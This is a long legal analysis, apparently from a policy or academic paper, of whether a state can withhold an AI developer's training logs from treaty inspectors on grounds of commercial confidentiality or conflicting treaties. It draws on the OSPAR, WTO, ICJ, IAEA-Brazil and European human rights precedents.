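In 1996, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a company wholly owned by the British government, finished building a plant at Sellafield to make mixed oxide (MOX) reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium. Under European law, the plant could open only if its economic and other benefits justified the harm its radiation might do to health. British authorities therefore obtained two reports from consultants on the business case and published both with passages removed.

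Ireland opposed the plant because it would discharge radioactive waste into the Irish Sea. Ireland requested the full reports under Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention, a 1992 treaty on pollution in the north-east Atlantic. Under that article, parties "shall ensure that their competent authorities are required to make available" certain information to anyone who makes a reasonable request.

The withheld information was BNFL's and fell into 14 categories, including the price of the fuel, expected sales, the number of employees and the likely number of plutonium shipments. One of the consultancies had advised withholding anything that would help competitors measure their own operations against BNFL's or take its customers. BNFL objected to the version of the second report that the consultants proposed to publish, but ministers made the final decision. In October 2000 the government told Ireland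 that it did not want to harm an enterprise's commercial interests by disclosing confidential information.

Ireland began arbitration in June 2001. The tribunal dismissed its claims but accepted the argument that matters most for State A (award reprinted in United Nations, *Dispute Concerning Access to Information Under Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention*, 2003).

The British government argued that it met Article 9 by having regulations under which people could request environmental information. It said that if Ireland disliked a refusal, it should go to the English courts. Two of the three arbitrators, Gavan Griffith and Lord Mustill, disagreed. They held that Article 9(1) creates an obligation of result, so a state must actually disclose information that the article covers and no exception protects. The treaty's drafters used weaker verbs elsewhere, such as "establish", when they wanted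 only a system or a plan. The paragraph on exceptions mentions national legal systems, but Article 9(1) does not. The two arbitrators added that a state remains responsible to other states for what its authorities do, even if a treaty leaves the work to a national system.

The chairman, W. Michael Reisman, thought this reading gave seven words of the treaty no effect. Parties had to ensure that their authorities "are required to" disclose, which in his view meant adjusting national law and leaving disputes over individual refusals to national courts. He also pointed out that Article 9 gives authorities at most two months to answer a request, and that no international arbitration could work that fast. If an AI agreement used the same wording and a tribunal followed Reisman, A could comply by passing a good inspection statute, and the other parties would have to seek F's logs through A's courts.

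Griffith and Mustill read "shall ensure" more strictly than the Seabed Disputes Chamber read a similar phrase in 2011, when it found only a duty to make an effort. The readings probably differ because of whose conduct the state had to ensure. The OSPAR Convention's duty covered the state's own authorities, which a government can instruct, whereas the Chamber was dealing with private mining companies. A is in the United Kingdom's position if its ministry already has a copy of F's logs, but if the only copy is on F's servers, A can argue that it is closer to a state that sponsors a mining company.

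### Why Ireland lost

Reisman and Mustill decided the case on what the treaty covered. Article 9(2) limits the disclosure duty to information on the state of the sea area, on activities or measures "adversely affecting or likely to affect it", and on measures introduced under the convention. They found that none of the 14 categories could plausibly count as information on the state of the sea, and that Ireland had not shown that the items in them were likely to affect the sea adversely.

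Ireland had argued that there would be no plant without the business case, and no discharges without the plant. Reisman and Mustill replied that, by this reasoning, anything that helped an activity happen, however remotely, would be part of that activity. They added that the treaty's drafters could have adopted such a broad test but had not.

Article 9(3)(d) of the convention contains an exception for company secrets, which lets parties provide for refusing a request that affects "commercial and industrial confidentiality, including intellectual property". The tribunal did not decide whether BNFL's figures qualified. Towards the end of the hearing, the two governments had agreed to argue about confidentiality at a further hearing, and only if Ireland won on the earlier points. Ireland lost, so the award records that its claim about the exception "does not arise". The Permanent Court of Arbitration's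 short official account of the case, *OSPAR Arbitration (Ireland v. United Kingdom)*, describes the outcome in the same way. The award is therefore no authority for the view that a company's secrets excuse a state from a duty to disclose.

In its one remark about the exception, the majority agreed with Ireland that a tribunal could consult current international law and practice when deciding whether a state may invoke commercial confidentiality, but it refused to apply standards that were still evolving.

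Griffith dissented from the result. Ministers had approved the plant by weighing its economic benefits against its environmental harm, and he could not see why the treaty should cover information about the harm but not the benefits. He accepted that much of the material was commercial, but thought this should be considered under the confidentiality exception and did not take the reports outside the treaty altogether. Even he did not reject the confidentiality plea, but he wanted the further hearing, at which the United Kingdom would have had to defend its cuts.

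The order of these questions matters to the state withholding information. The majority could decide whether the treaty covered the 14 categories by looking only at the categories themselves, but it said that ruling on the exception would have required a detailed examination of their contents. If A can persuade a tribunal that the AI agreement does not cover training logs, it wins without having to show that any part of F's logs is secret. If the tribunal finds that the logs are covered, A has to justify each item it withholds.

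### Canada's aircraft loans

In the late 1990s, Brazil and Canada each accused the other of subsidising its regional jet manufacturer. One of Brazil's complaints concerned Canada's state-owned export lender, the Export Development Corporation, which had helped to finance a purchase by the American airline ASA. Export finance can be a prohibited subsidy under WTO rules, but only if its terms are better than the market would offer. Brazil had little evidence beyond the airline's public financial filings, so the WTO panel hearing the case asked Canada for the terms.

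Canada refused to disclose the terms, saying they were confidential business information and that the panel's procedures did not protect them well enough. Yet Canada had proposed those procedures itself, and the panel had made only one change, at Brazil's request. Canada also argued that it did not have to answer until Brazil had made a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to win if nobody rebutted it.

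The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, rejected both excuses in 1999. The WTO's rules on disputes say that a member "should respond promptly and fully" when a panel asks for information. Canada argued that this was only a request, but the Appellate Body held that it was a duty, because otherwise a government could stop a panel from finding the facts and deny its opponent any real chance to have the dispute resolved. It said that Canada could not ask for special procedures and then decide on its own that they were inadequate, and found it curious that Canada wanted the same procedures used again on appeal. It added that a panel may need the missing information to judge whether there is a prima facie case.

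Brazil asked for both a ruling that Canada should have answered and an adverse inference, which is a finding of fact against a party because it withheld evidence it could have produced. Here the finding would have been that the loan was on better than market terms. The European Communities, the European Union's forerunner in trade matters, objected that a panel could draw one only where a treaty expressly allowed it. The WTO's subsidies agreement does so for one class of subsidy, for which panels "should draw adverse inferences" if a party does not cooperate. The Appellate Body saw no logical reason why the drafters would have withheld the power in disputes over prohibited export subsidies, which are presumed to do harm. It regarded such inferences as an ordinary part of finding facts, not a punishment.

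However, the panel declined to draw the inference because Brazil had not tried to show that ASA's loan was cheaper than a commercial one. The Appellate Body said that it might well have decided differently itself, but it could not say that the panel had made a legal error. The claim therefore remained "not proven", and Canada won on this point even though it had no acceptable excuse for withholding the information.

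Canada did not win the whole case. The Appellate Body upheld a finding that another Canadian programme, which funded technology projects, had given the aircraft industry illegal export subsidies. The panel had based that finding on sixteen facts, many about how the programme described its aims and chose its projects. The Appellate Body also left Brazil free to complain about the loans again. Brazil did so in 2001, and the next year a new panel found that Canadian financing for several aircraft sales was unlawful. In *Dispute Settlement*, a statement made after the 1999 ruling, the Government of Canada drew other members' attention to the power to make adverse inferences.

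### American carmakers' plans for Indonesia

A government can also damage its own case by keeping its companies' secrets. In 1996 Indonesia exempted a "national car", the Timor, from import duties and a sales tax, although the first cars came from Korea. The United States complained that this had caused serious prejudice to its industry. It said that Ford and Chrysler had dropped plans to sell new models in Indonesia as a result.

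To prove that, the United States had to show that the plans had existed and that the companies had abandoned them because of the Timor. The obvious evidence was in the carmakers' business plans and internal memoranda, which they regarded as confidential. The panel received little more than general assertions. In its 1998 report, it found this disturbing because the companies must have had plenty of documents that would have supported the claim. It held that a complainant could not use confidentiality to excuse its failure to provide the evidence that the subsidies agreement required.

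The American claim of serious prejudice failed. But according to the WTO's summary of the case, the panel did find serious prejudice to cars from the European Communities, because the tax and duty exemptions had led to significant price undercutting. The European claim depended on the prices of cars already on sale, so proving it did not require anyone's secret plans.

The panel did not have to draw an adverse inference against the United States, because the side that must prove something loses if it offers no proof, whatever its reason for withholding it. An AI agreement could put A in the same position by requiring it to prove that F's covered racks took no part in the suspected training run, which would go further than the Chemical Weapons Convention's duty of reasonable effort. A would then lose on that point if it offered no proof. If the accuser had to prove that the racks did take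 part, the accuser would be in Brazil's position in the loan dispute.

### What can a refusal prove?

The other parties might complain that A failed to give access it had promised, in which case the refusal is itself the breach and nobody needs to infer anything. They might also complain that F trained a model above the limit, but A's refusal is at most evidence of that.

International judges have been cautious about how much weight to give such evidence. The Appellate Body cited the International Court of Justice's 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, which concerned mines that had damaged two British warships in Albanian waters. The court said that the victim of a breach often cannot obtain direct proof and should therefore be allowed "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". It inferred that Albania must have known about the mines because Albania kept a close watch on the strait. But it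 required that such inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. In the same case, the United Kingdom refused to produce certain naval orders, citing naval secrecy, and the court drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal.

The court was similarly restrained in *Bosnian Genocide* in 2007. Serbia had produced minutes of its defence council with passages blacked out, and Bosnia asked the court to order the full text. The court declined, and said only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the court might draw its own conclusions.

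Suppose the other parties take A to a tribunal over F's training run. They have electricity readings showing that the data centre drew about 70 megawatts continuously for four months, and customs records for 50,000 advanced chips. This evidence proves that F did a great deal of computing, but not that it trained one very large model, since the chips might have been serving thousands of customers. The training logs would show which it did. A can obtain them, and the tribunal has offered to keep them confidential. If A still refuses to produce them, the tribunal could reasonably infer that they would show a single run above the limit.

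Now suppose the accusers have only an anonymous message from someone who says he used to work at F. A's refusal may look suspicious, but one would also expect a government to refuse if it were protecting an innocent company with valuable secrets. The panel in the aircraft case would probably have found too little evidence to support an inference. A government that intends to withhold the logs therefore has a reason to keep other evidence scarce, for instance by discouraging power companies from publishing data. The United States made a similar point in the aircraft case, warning that if governments could choose what to hand over without consequence, the more secretive ones would have an advantage over the open ones.

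### Showing secrets to a tribunal without publishing them

A plea of confidentiality gets weaker once somebody offers a safe way to examine the material. The panel in the aircraft case had offered one through special procedures for "business confidential information". Only approved people who had signed a non-disclosure declaration could see the documents, and only in certain places. When the panel finished its work, each government had to return the other's papers and destroy any tapes or transcripts that contained that information.

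The European Communities disliked this arrangement. It required a government that received documents to keep them in a safe at its diplomatic mission and let its opponent inspect the safe, which the Europeans regarded as close to giving up the mission's immunity. They also said their officials could not sign the declarations without breaching their conditions of service. The United States replied that one member's national laws could not deprive another of its rights under the WTO agreement. This reply essentially applied the rule in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention to staff regulations.

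The Appellate Body did not settle that argument, because it decided that special procedures were unnecessary on appeal. WTO rules already oblige every member to keep the proceedings confidential, and each government is responsible for the lawyers and consultants it chooses. The panel's secret papers would be kept in a locked cabinet at the Appellate Body's secretariat. Later panels have nevertheless adopted separate rules when they thought a case needed them. For example, the annexes to the WTO's *Indonesia* (2017), a report on steel imports, include additional working procedures for business confidential information.

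The OSPAR tribunal let Ireland's independent lawyers read the unredacted reports in a reading room at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, after they signed confidentiality undertakings. The lawyers could take notes during the hearing, but they could not copy the notes and had to hand them in afterwards for destruction. Ireland also wanted its expert witness to see the unredacted reports. The tribunal declined for the time being but said it would reconsider if his exclusion made it difficult to reach a decision.

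An AI dispute would probably run into that difficulty immediately. A lawyer can understand the price of nuclear fuel, but few lawyers could tell from a training log whether F had split one large run into several smaller ones. A technical expert would have to read the log, and the best-qualified experts may work for F's competitors or expect to. Even after handing back their notes, they would remember any useful training method they had seen.

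F could also point out that Brazil's appeal papers, which went to the United States and the European Communities as well, included some of the material that Canada had marked as confidential. Brazil maintained that the material did not deserve special protection and that it had followed the rules. Even if Brazil was right, that would do little to reassure a company whose figures were in the file.

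These risks are a reason to design the procedure carefully, for example by using a few experts whom both sides accept and who agree not to work for a competitor for some years. They give A little excuse for refusing to produce anything. A could propose better protection before the tribunal rules, as Canada did. Canada's experience suggests that after the ruling, A would have to accept the tribunal's procedure or appeal, if it could.

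### Brazil's covered centrifuges

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende. Enrichment plants use centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the type of uranium needed for reactor fuel. They can also make material for weapons. The IAEA wanted to see the centrifuges at Resende, as it did elsewhere. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), it was inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities at the time.

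Inspectors who arrived in April could not see many of the centrifuge components. As Arms Control Today reported, Brazil restricted them to the area around the plant and to monitoring the uranium entering and leaving it. Brazil said it was protecting proprietary technology. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* explains that the design used two magnetic bearings instead of one, which Brazil considered a significant commercial advantage. Brazil also reportedly worried that two hours' warning would be too short to cover the sensitive parts.

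These secrets belonged to the state more than to any private business. RANE's *Brazil's First Steps Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2004) describes the plant as state-owned. Nuclear Industries of Brazil operated it, and the Brazilian Navy had developed and built the centrifuges, according to *Brazil is open to inspection of nuclear facilities* (2004), a report by the Brazilian state news agency EBC. Because a navy is an organ of the state, Brazil could hardly have claimed that a company was defying it, and it made no such claim. Its science minister, Eduardo Campos, said that Brazil would help the inspectors while protecting its technology, "as all countries in the world do".

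Brazil and the agency negotiated a compromise, and no court ruled on whether Brazil had broken its obligations. On 19 October Brazil let inspectors see the centrifuges' pipes and valves but kept other components behind panels. Pipes and valves show how uranium gas moves from one machine to the next, which helps inspectors judge what a plant is set up to produce without revealing how the bearings work. Inspectors returned on 16 November to check information about the next steps before enrichment could begin (Arms Control Today, *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*, 2005).

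The two sides described the result a little differently. Campos announced that the agency had authorised enrichment. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, confirmed only "an agreement in principle" on how to verify the plant, according to MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004). The Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact* reported that his spokeswoman told reporters the agency was still assessing the inspection approach. According to the Arms Control Association, a compromise apparently let Brazil keep the bearings in the plant's first module covered.

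Brazil had a reasonable legal argument for withholding some information. NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions* points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires the inspections, says they should avoid "hampering the economic and technological development of the parties". Brazil had not accepted the Additional Protocol, so it could not use the protocol's managed access clause, but it negotiated what was effectively the same arrangement. The head of its nuclear commission, Odair Dias Gonçalves, later insisted that Brazil had never denied access. He told TerraDaily that the centrifuges at an earlier pilot plant had stood behind the same panels and that inspectors had not objected.

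*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, published in *Science* in 2004 while the talks were still going on, warned that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran and any other treaty member that built an enrichment plant. One country's compromise does not legally bind the agency elsewhere, but it is hard in negotiations to refuse one government what another has already received. The first state to cover its racks under an AI agreement may therefore set the terms for everyone.

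Brazil also had a reason to settle: it wanted to start enriching uranium by the end of the year and needed an arrangement with the agency first, so every month of argument delayed its own plant. A might not have such a reason, because F may have finished training its model before the inspectors arrive. Delay would then not hurt A, and it would give F time to lose the logs.

### How far do these disputes carry?

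No tribunal in the four disputes accepted a company's secrecy as an excuse for breaking a disclosure duty that applied. But this doesn't show that the plea never works. The OSPAR tribunal never reached the question, so its award doesn't show that the plea works either, though the exception in that treaty might well have protected some of BNFL's figures. At Resende, Brazil won a real concession by invoking commercial secrecy in bargaining.

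The four disputes are also a poor guide to what happens when a private company defies its government. No company in them kept the police off its premises. The British government owned BNFL and had the full reports in its files. Canada owned the lender, and the Appellate Body thought it safe to assume that Canada had the loan terms, since it never said otherwise. Brazil owned the plant. Each of these governments could have provided what the other side wanted. Only the American carmakers were private companies holding their own documents, and in that dispute the government needed the information to prove its own claim.

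Only Resende involved a physical inspection, and none of the disputes concerned AI. The reasoning about evidence should still transfer fairly well to an AI agreement that gives a tribunal the power to find facts, because judges in any field have to decide what to make of a party that will not show its documents. The duty to answer transfers less well, because Canada owed the panel an answer under a rule that the WTO's members had agreed to. If the AI agreement has no such rule and no tribunal, the other parties will be in the IAEA's position at Resende, and what they see of F's data centre will depend on how badly A wants something from them.

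## What if the company's rights come from another treaty?

State A might cite another treaty instead of its own law. Suppose F belongs to a parent company in State C, and A has a treaty with C that protects investments by C's companies. A tells the other parties to the AI agreement that it cannot open F's data centre to inspectors without breaking that treaty. This confidentiality plea is stronger than the others, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars only excuses drawn from internal law. A's obligation to C is international law, normally of the same rank as the AI agreement.

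State A still has to show that the other treaty forbids what the AI agreement requires. Most treaties that protect companies only attach conditions to an inspection or make the state pay for damage the inspection causes. State A can meet those conditions, or pay, and still admit the inspectors.

Senegal tried a similar argument over Hissène Habré. It cited a 2010 ruling by a West African court that allowed it to try him only before a special tribunal of an international character. The International Court of Justice rejected this excuse. Senegal then satisfied both courts by working with the African Union to set up special chambers inside its own court system, with a presiding judge from Burkina Faso. The chambers convicted Habré in 2016.

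### Does TRIPS forbid disclosure to inspectors?

F's lawyers will probably start with Article 39 of TRIPS, which requires states to let companies protect their trade secrets against dishonest use. In the text published by the WTO, the test is whether someone acted "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". Examples in a footnote include breach of confidence. The footnote also covers buying a secret from someone who obtained it that way, if the buyer knew this or was grossly negligent in not knowing.

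A therefore owes F a legal remedy against dishonest rivals. An inspector who reads a log under a treaty right and must keep its contents secret does nothing that the footnote describes.

Other parts of TRIPS provide for states to compel disclosure sometimes. Under Article 43, courts in intellectual property cases must be able to order a party to produce evidence it controls, with protection for confidential information where appropriate. If the party refuses without good reason, a state may let its courts decide based on what the other side has presented.

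Article 39.3 comes closest to banning disclosure by governments. It covers test data that companies must submit before they can sell medicines or farm chemicals that use new chemical entities. Governments must not disclose the data unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or they take steps to prevent unfair commercial use. F's training logs are not data of this kind, and even if the rule covered them, A could show them to inspectors under a strict duty of secrecy.

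TRIPS could cause A more trouble after a leak. Suppose an inspector sells F's training method to a rival in A, and A's law prevents F from suing the rival because the information came from a treaty inspection. A would have denied F the remedy that Article 39 requires. A could avoid this by letting F sue the rival, even if the inspector had immunity. A owes its TRIPS duties only to nationals of other WTO members, so it could not cite those duties if the secrets belonged to one of its own companies.

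### The security exception in TRIPS

If Article 39 did prevent an inspection, A might rely on Article 73. Among other things, that article lets a state take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

A dispute about pirated sports broadcasts tested this wording. Saudi Arabia broke off relations with Qatar in 2017, and a pirate service called beoutQ began showing the Qatari broadcaster beIN's programmes. A WTO panel found in June 2020 that Saudi Arabia had prevented beIN from enforcing its rights in Saudi courts. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the panel also found that Saudi Arabia had brought no criminal proceedings against beoutQ, despite evidence that people under Saudi jurisdiction ran the service.

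The United States had told the panel that the exception was "self-judging", meaning that each state decides for itself whether it applies (USTR's *Third Party Submission of the United States of America* (2019)). The panel instead followed an earlier report about Russian restrictions on transit, under which the panel itself decides whether there is an emergency and then whether the state's action has a plausible connection to its security. The panel noted that the two sides and most of the other participating states agreed with this approach, and that the exception was worded identically in both cases. IELP Blog's *Saudi Arabia-IP Rights and the security exception* (2020) questioned how readily the panel adopted this reading.

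The panel accepted that there was an emergency and that this excused the obstacles to beIN's lawsuits. It did not excuse the failure to prosecute beoutQ, a pirate broadcaster, because it saw no plausible link between that failure and the country's security. Saudi Arabia appealed, and the WTO never adopted the report.

On the panel's reading, A could not rely on Article 73 to justify a routine inspection in peacetime, but it should not need to, since Article 39 already leaves it free to admit inspectors. A also cannot use Article 73 to keep inspectors out. Another paragraph of the article lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, but this limits only its obligations under TRIPS, not those under the AI agreement.

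### What F's foreign owner could claim

More than two thousand bilateral investment treaties are in force. Most let a foreign investor bring a claim against the host state before arbitrators, so F's parent could proceed without C's help. Many also list intellectual property and know-how as protected investments, which could include trade secrets.

These treaties usually permit expropriation if the state acts for a public purpose, without discrimination and with due process, and pays compensation. Arbitrators may treat regulation as indirect expropriation if it has destroyed nearly all of an investment's value. A three-day inspection that leaves F with its chips, models and customers would destroy far less value than that. A leak of F's main training method might come closer, particularly if the arbitrators valued the method separately from the rest of the business.

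A could also rely on the police-powers doctrine, under which a state does not expropriate property when it regulates in good faith, proportionately and without discrimination to protect the public. Uruguay required health warnings over 80 per cent of each cigarette packet and allowed only one variant of each brand, and the tobacco company Philip Morris claimed that these rules expropriated its trademarks. In 2016 the arbitrators rejected the claim, partly because the business had kept most of its value and partly because the rules were a valid use of police powers. The doctrine should similarly support an inspection system that covered every large AI developer. A would have a much weaker case if inspectors only ever visited foreign-owned data centres.

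These treaties also usually include a promise of fair and equitable treatment, which is vaguer and so riskier for A. Arbitrators ask whether the state acted arbitrarily, denied the investor a fair procedure or defeated expectations it had created. If A's minister had persuaded the parent to invest by promising in writing that no foreign official would ever enter the site, the parent would have a serious claim. A general hope that the law will stay the same is seldom enough. Philip Morris also lost on this point, though one of the three arbitrators dissented over the rule on brand variants.

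An investor that wins its claim usually receives money. If arbitrators awarded F's parent, the investor from C, 300 million dollars for a leaked training method, A would have to pay, just as it might owe compensation under its own law. That prospect does not release A from its promise to the other parties to the AI agreement, because A can both admit the inspectors and pay the investor. A small state might still find the risk of such an award a very good reason not to join the agreement.

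### Paraguay's treaty with Germany

Governments sometimes justify refusing to act by citing an investment treaty that does not forbid the action. *Rights for people, rules for corporations*, published by the advocacy group Both ENDS, describes how Paraguay's Senate refused to expropriate an estate for families who had settled on it. The Senate said that taking the land from its German owners would violate a 1993 investment treaty with Germany. The families, the owners and the state later settled out of court, and the families stayed.

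The Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered the same excuse in *Sawhoyamaxa v. Paraguay* (2006). The Sawhoyamaxa, an indigenous community in the Chaco region, had been seeking the return of ancestral land since the early 1990s. Two companies owned the land, roughly 14,400 hectares, and refused to sell it. In November 2000 the Senate rejected a bill to expropriate it. Members of the community meanwhile lived beside a public road. Paraguay argued that the companies had registered titles and were using the land productively, and that the treaty with Germany protected the owner.

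Paraguay never gave the Court a copy of the treaty, but said it allowed expropriation for a public purpose. The Court said this could justify returning the land. It added that a commercial treaty could not excuse a breach of the American Convention on Human Rights. It considered that convention to be in a class of its own because it creates rights for individuals and does not depend entirely on reciprocity among states.

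The first of these reasons applies directly to A. If the treaty with C lets A interfere with F's property on certain conditions, A can meet those conditions and admit the inspectors. The second reason does not help the accusing states, because an AI agreement would be a reciprocal bargain between states. It could count against them if A relied on a human rights treaty.

The Court left Paraguay to weigh the community's claim against the owners' titles, and did not hold that the claim automatically outranked them. If Paraguay had objective reasons for not returning the original land, it could offer other land of equal size and quality. Paraguay finally passed a law expropriating the estate in 2014.

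### Can a company have a right to privacy?

Only some states could rely on a human rights treaty to protect F itself. The Inter-American Court said in 2016 that companies do not have rights of their own under the American Convention. The European Convention on Human Rights does protect companies, but it binds only the 46 members of the Council of Europe, which do not include the United States or China.

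Article 8 of the European Convention protects a person's "home" and "correspondence". In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held for the first time that a company's offices can be its home. In November 1985, French inspectors had gone to the head offices and branches of several road builders simultaneously, looking for evidence of unlawful agreements over contracts, and had seized several thousand documents. They had no warrant, and no senior police officer was present. A 1945 ordinance let officials decide the number, length and scope of inspections.

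The Court accepted that France had a legitimate aim and needed to stop evidence from disappearing, but it found a violation because French law did not adequately protect the companies against abuse. The three companies had paid fines totalling 14 million francs and asked for the money back. The Court refused but awarded each of them 5,000 euros plus some costs.

*Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013) had the opposite outcome, although the authorities demanded far more data. Norwegian tax auditors ordered a company to let them copy an entire server that it shared with two other companies. The server contained employees' private messages and confidential business information, much of it irrelevant to the audit. No judge had approved the order in advance, but the Court found no violation, by five votes to two.

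Norway's safeguards were decisive. The company had received a year's notice of the audit. When it complained about the copying, the auditors sealed the backup tape in an envelope until the authorities decided the complaint. The companies could send a representative to watch the auditors open it, and the auditors had to return or destroy whatever they did not need. The Court also gave Norway more latitude because the measure was aimed at companies, not individuals. It noted that the companies had chosen to mix their files on one server, as F might mix its own logs with a hospital's records.

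The Norwegian case does not necessarily cover everything A might do to F. Norway's auditors could not force their way in if the company refused. If A sent police to open F's gate, the inspection would be more like the French one, and A would need stronger safeguards. The Norwegian procedure was also slow. The tax office held the tape for almost six years and repeatedly postponed its review while the companies went to court. If A sealed a copy of F's logs on Monday, F's engineer could no longer destroy the evidence, but the inspectors would still not have seen it by nine on Tuesday.

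Later judgments also depended on safeguards. Wolters Kluwer's *Strasbourg's Long Shadow* explains that the Czech Republic lost a case in 2014 because its courts had not properly reviewed a raid on a bakery company. France lost another in 2015 after officials took entire email accounts, including correspondence with lawyers, and the reviewing court did not examine which documents they should not have taken. Neither judgment required a prior warrant.

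In *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy's tax inspections of business premises violated Article 8, even though they had a general basis in Italian law. Officials did not have to give reasons for an inspection, and a company had no effective way to challenge one afterwards. A statute that let inspectors look at whatever they liked in F's data centre would have the same weakness.

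The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach in *Inspections by a competition authority* (July 2026). Portugal's competition authority had seized business emails with a prosecutor's approval but without a court order. The Court held that this is acceptable in principle if the law sets strict limits and a court can fully review the seizure afterwards. But access to data on a phone or computer that someone also uses privately may need prior approval from a court or an independent administrative body, because the data can reveal a great deal about that person's life. If one of F's engineers kept the only copy of a training log on such a laptop, an EU state might need that approval before inspectors could read it.

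These cases leave A a good deal of room to inspect F, but they restrict how it does so. A would violate the European Convention if it gave inspectors unlimited power over F's files. It could, however, let them read the relevant logs under a clear statute with prompt court review.

### Reading the two treaties together

Before deciding which treaty prevails, a tribunal would try to interpret the two treaties so that A could comply with both. Article 31(3)(c) of the United Nations' Vienna Convention requires it to take account of other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. If the AI agreement promised only "access to training records", the tribunal could read this to include access through a program that hides F's training methods, but it could hardly read a deadline of "within 24 hours" to mean "within two weeks".

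This approach is harder to use when the two treaties have different parties. In a 2006 dispute about genetically modified crops, a WTO panel held that it had to take account only of rules binding on all WTO members. On that view, the United States and China could object if a tribunal used the European Convention, which binds neither of them, to narrow an agreement they had both joined.

If interpretation cannot reconcile the two treaties, the next step is Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, which deals with successive treaties on the same subject matter. Lawyers disagree about how similar the subjects must be. A study group of the International Law Commission suggested in 2006 that two treaties share a subject matter if performing one affects the performance of the other. An investment treaty and an AI agreement could meet that test if they imposed incompatible duties over F's logs.

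Suppose A and C made their investment treaty in 1998 and both join the AI agreement in 2028. Under Article 30, the older treaty applies between them only as far as it is compatible with the newer one. C could hardly complain about an inspection it had agreed to. F's parent might still bring a claim, and the arbitrators would have to decide whether C's joining the AI agreement had reduced the parent's protection.

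If C stays out of the AI agreement, Article 30 does not solve A's problem. The investment treaty still governs relations between A and C, and the AI agreement governs those between A and the accusing state. C keeps its rights because, under Article 34, a treaty cannot impose obligations on an outside state without its consent. If A cannot perform both treaties, it has to choose which one to break, and under Article 30(5) it remains responsible to the state whose treaty rights it violates.

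A group of states also cannot simply agree among themselves to ignore a wider treaty. Under Article 41, some parties may modify a treaty between themselves only if the treaty allows it, or if the change leaves the other parties' rights intact and does not defeat the treaty's purpose. The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar principle to the United Kingdom in 2010. British forces had handed two detainees to Iraq, where they risked the death penalty, and the government said it had no legal right to keep them. The Court held that the United Kingdom could not use its arrangements with Iraq to escape its earlier duties under the European Convention. F's interest in its logs is much weaker than a detainee's interest in staying alive, but A could not assume that the AI agreement would override Article 8.

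### If the Security Council orders access

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, if a member's obligations under the Charter conflict with its obligations under any other international agreement, the Charter obligations prevail. These include the duty to carry out binding decisions of the Security Council. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention is expressly subject to Article 103.

In 2002 the Council required Iraq to give weapons inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any sites and records they wanted to see. If it made a similar order about F's data centre, A could not use TRIPS or its investment treaty with C as grounds to refuse. TRIPS also has its own exception for action under the Charter to maintain peace and security. An AI agreement alone would not have the priority that a Council order has, even if nearly every country joined it. The Council is unlikely to make such an order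 against the United States or China, since either could veto it.

F might keep some protection even then. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights considered Switzerland's confiscation of an Iraqi businessman's assets under a Security Council resolution. It held that Swiss courts still had to check that he had not been put on the sanctions list arbitrarily, because the resolution did not clearly exclude judicial review. By the same reasoning, A might have to let a judge check that an inspection was not arbitrary, unless the Council had clearly ruled this out. Article 103 would also not necessarily release A from compensating F's parent for a leaked secret, since A can pay compensation and still give access.

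### The case in which A cannot keep both promises

Two of A's treaties would conflict only if one required A to disclose a particular record and the other forbade that disclosure, with no exception for disclosure under safeguards or on payment. Ordinary trade secrets seldom create this situation, though military secrets might.

Suppose F trained the suspected model for C's armed forces. Under a military secrecy agreement, A has promised not to show C's classified information to another state without C's consent. C has classified everything about the training run, including how many chips it used and for how long. C has not joined the AI agreement and refuses to consent. The AI agreement requires A to show inspectors those figures within 24 hours and makes no exception for military information received from another state.

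A must breach either its agreement with C, by showing the inspectors the figures they need, or the AI agreement, by refusing. A program that hid F's methods would not solve this, because C has classified the figures themselves. Paying C would not solve it either, since A promised to keep the information secret, not to pay for disclosing it.

A's promise to C still does not excuse its refusal. The Articles on State Responsibility do not list a conflicting treaty among the circumstances precluding wrongfulness. They make an exception for peremptory norms, such as the ban on torture, from which states may never depart, but neither commercial nor military secrecy is a peremptory norm. A would have difficulty establishing necessity because it helped cause the conflict by making both promises. Its case would be even weaker if it had signed the secrecy agreement after joining the AI agreement.

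An interim order could also create a temporary conflict. Arbitrators hearing the parent's claim might tell A to keep the inspectors out until they had ruled, although appointing arbitrators usually takes months. The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding interim orders much faster. It mostly reserves them for threats to life or a risk of ill-treatment, but in 2017 it used one to stop a Georgian television company from passing to a former owner. If A received such an order on Monday afternoon, it would have to keep the logs from the inspectors or breach the European Convention. It could still order F to preserve the logs, give the inspectors whatever the order did not cover, and ask the court to lift the order quickly.

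## What must a state arrange at home before inspectors arrive?

State A could have avoided many of these disputes by changing its own law before it joined the AI agreement. Its officials needed the legal power to enter F's data centre, a judge who could authorise entry within hours, and a way to compensate F if a secret leaked. The United States faced the same problem with private chemical plants in the 1990s, while preparing to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government paid for detailed legal advice, but Congress did not follow much of it.

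### Which inspections need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches and usually requires officials to get a warrant from a judge before searching. Lawyers disagreed about whether it restricts international inspectors. Carnahan (1991), in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*, compared the inspectors to private individuals, whose searches the amendment does not cover. *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution*, a 1992 study by Stockton, Edward Tanzman and Barry Kellman for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, argued that the inspections would count as searches by the United States, because Congress would authorise them and American officials would take part.

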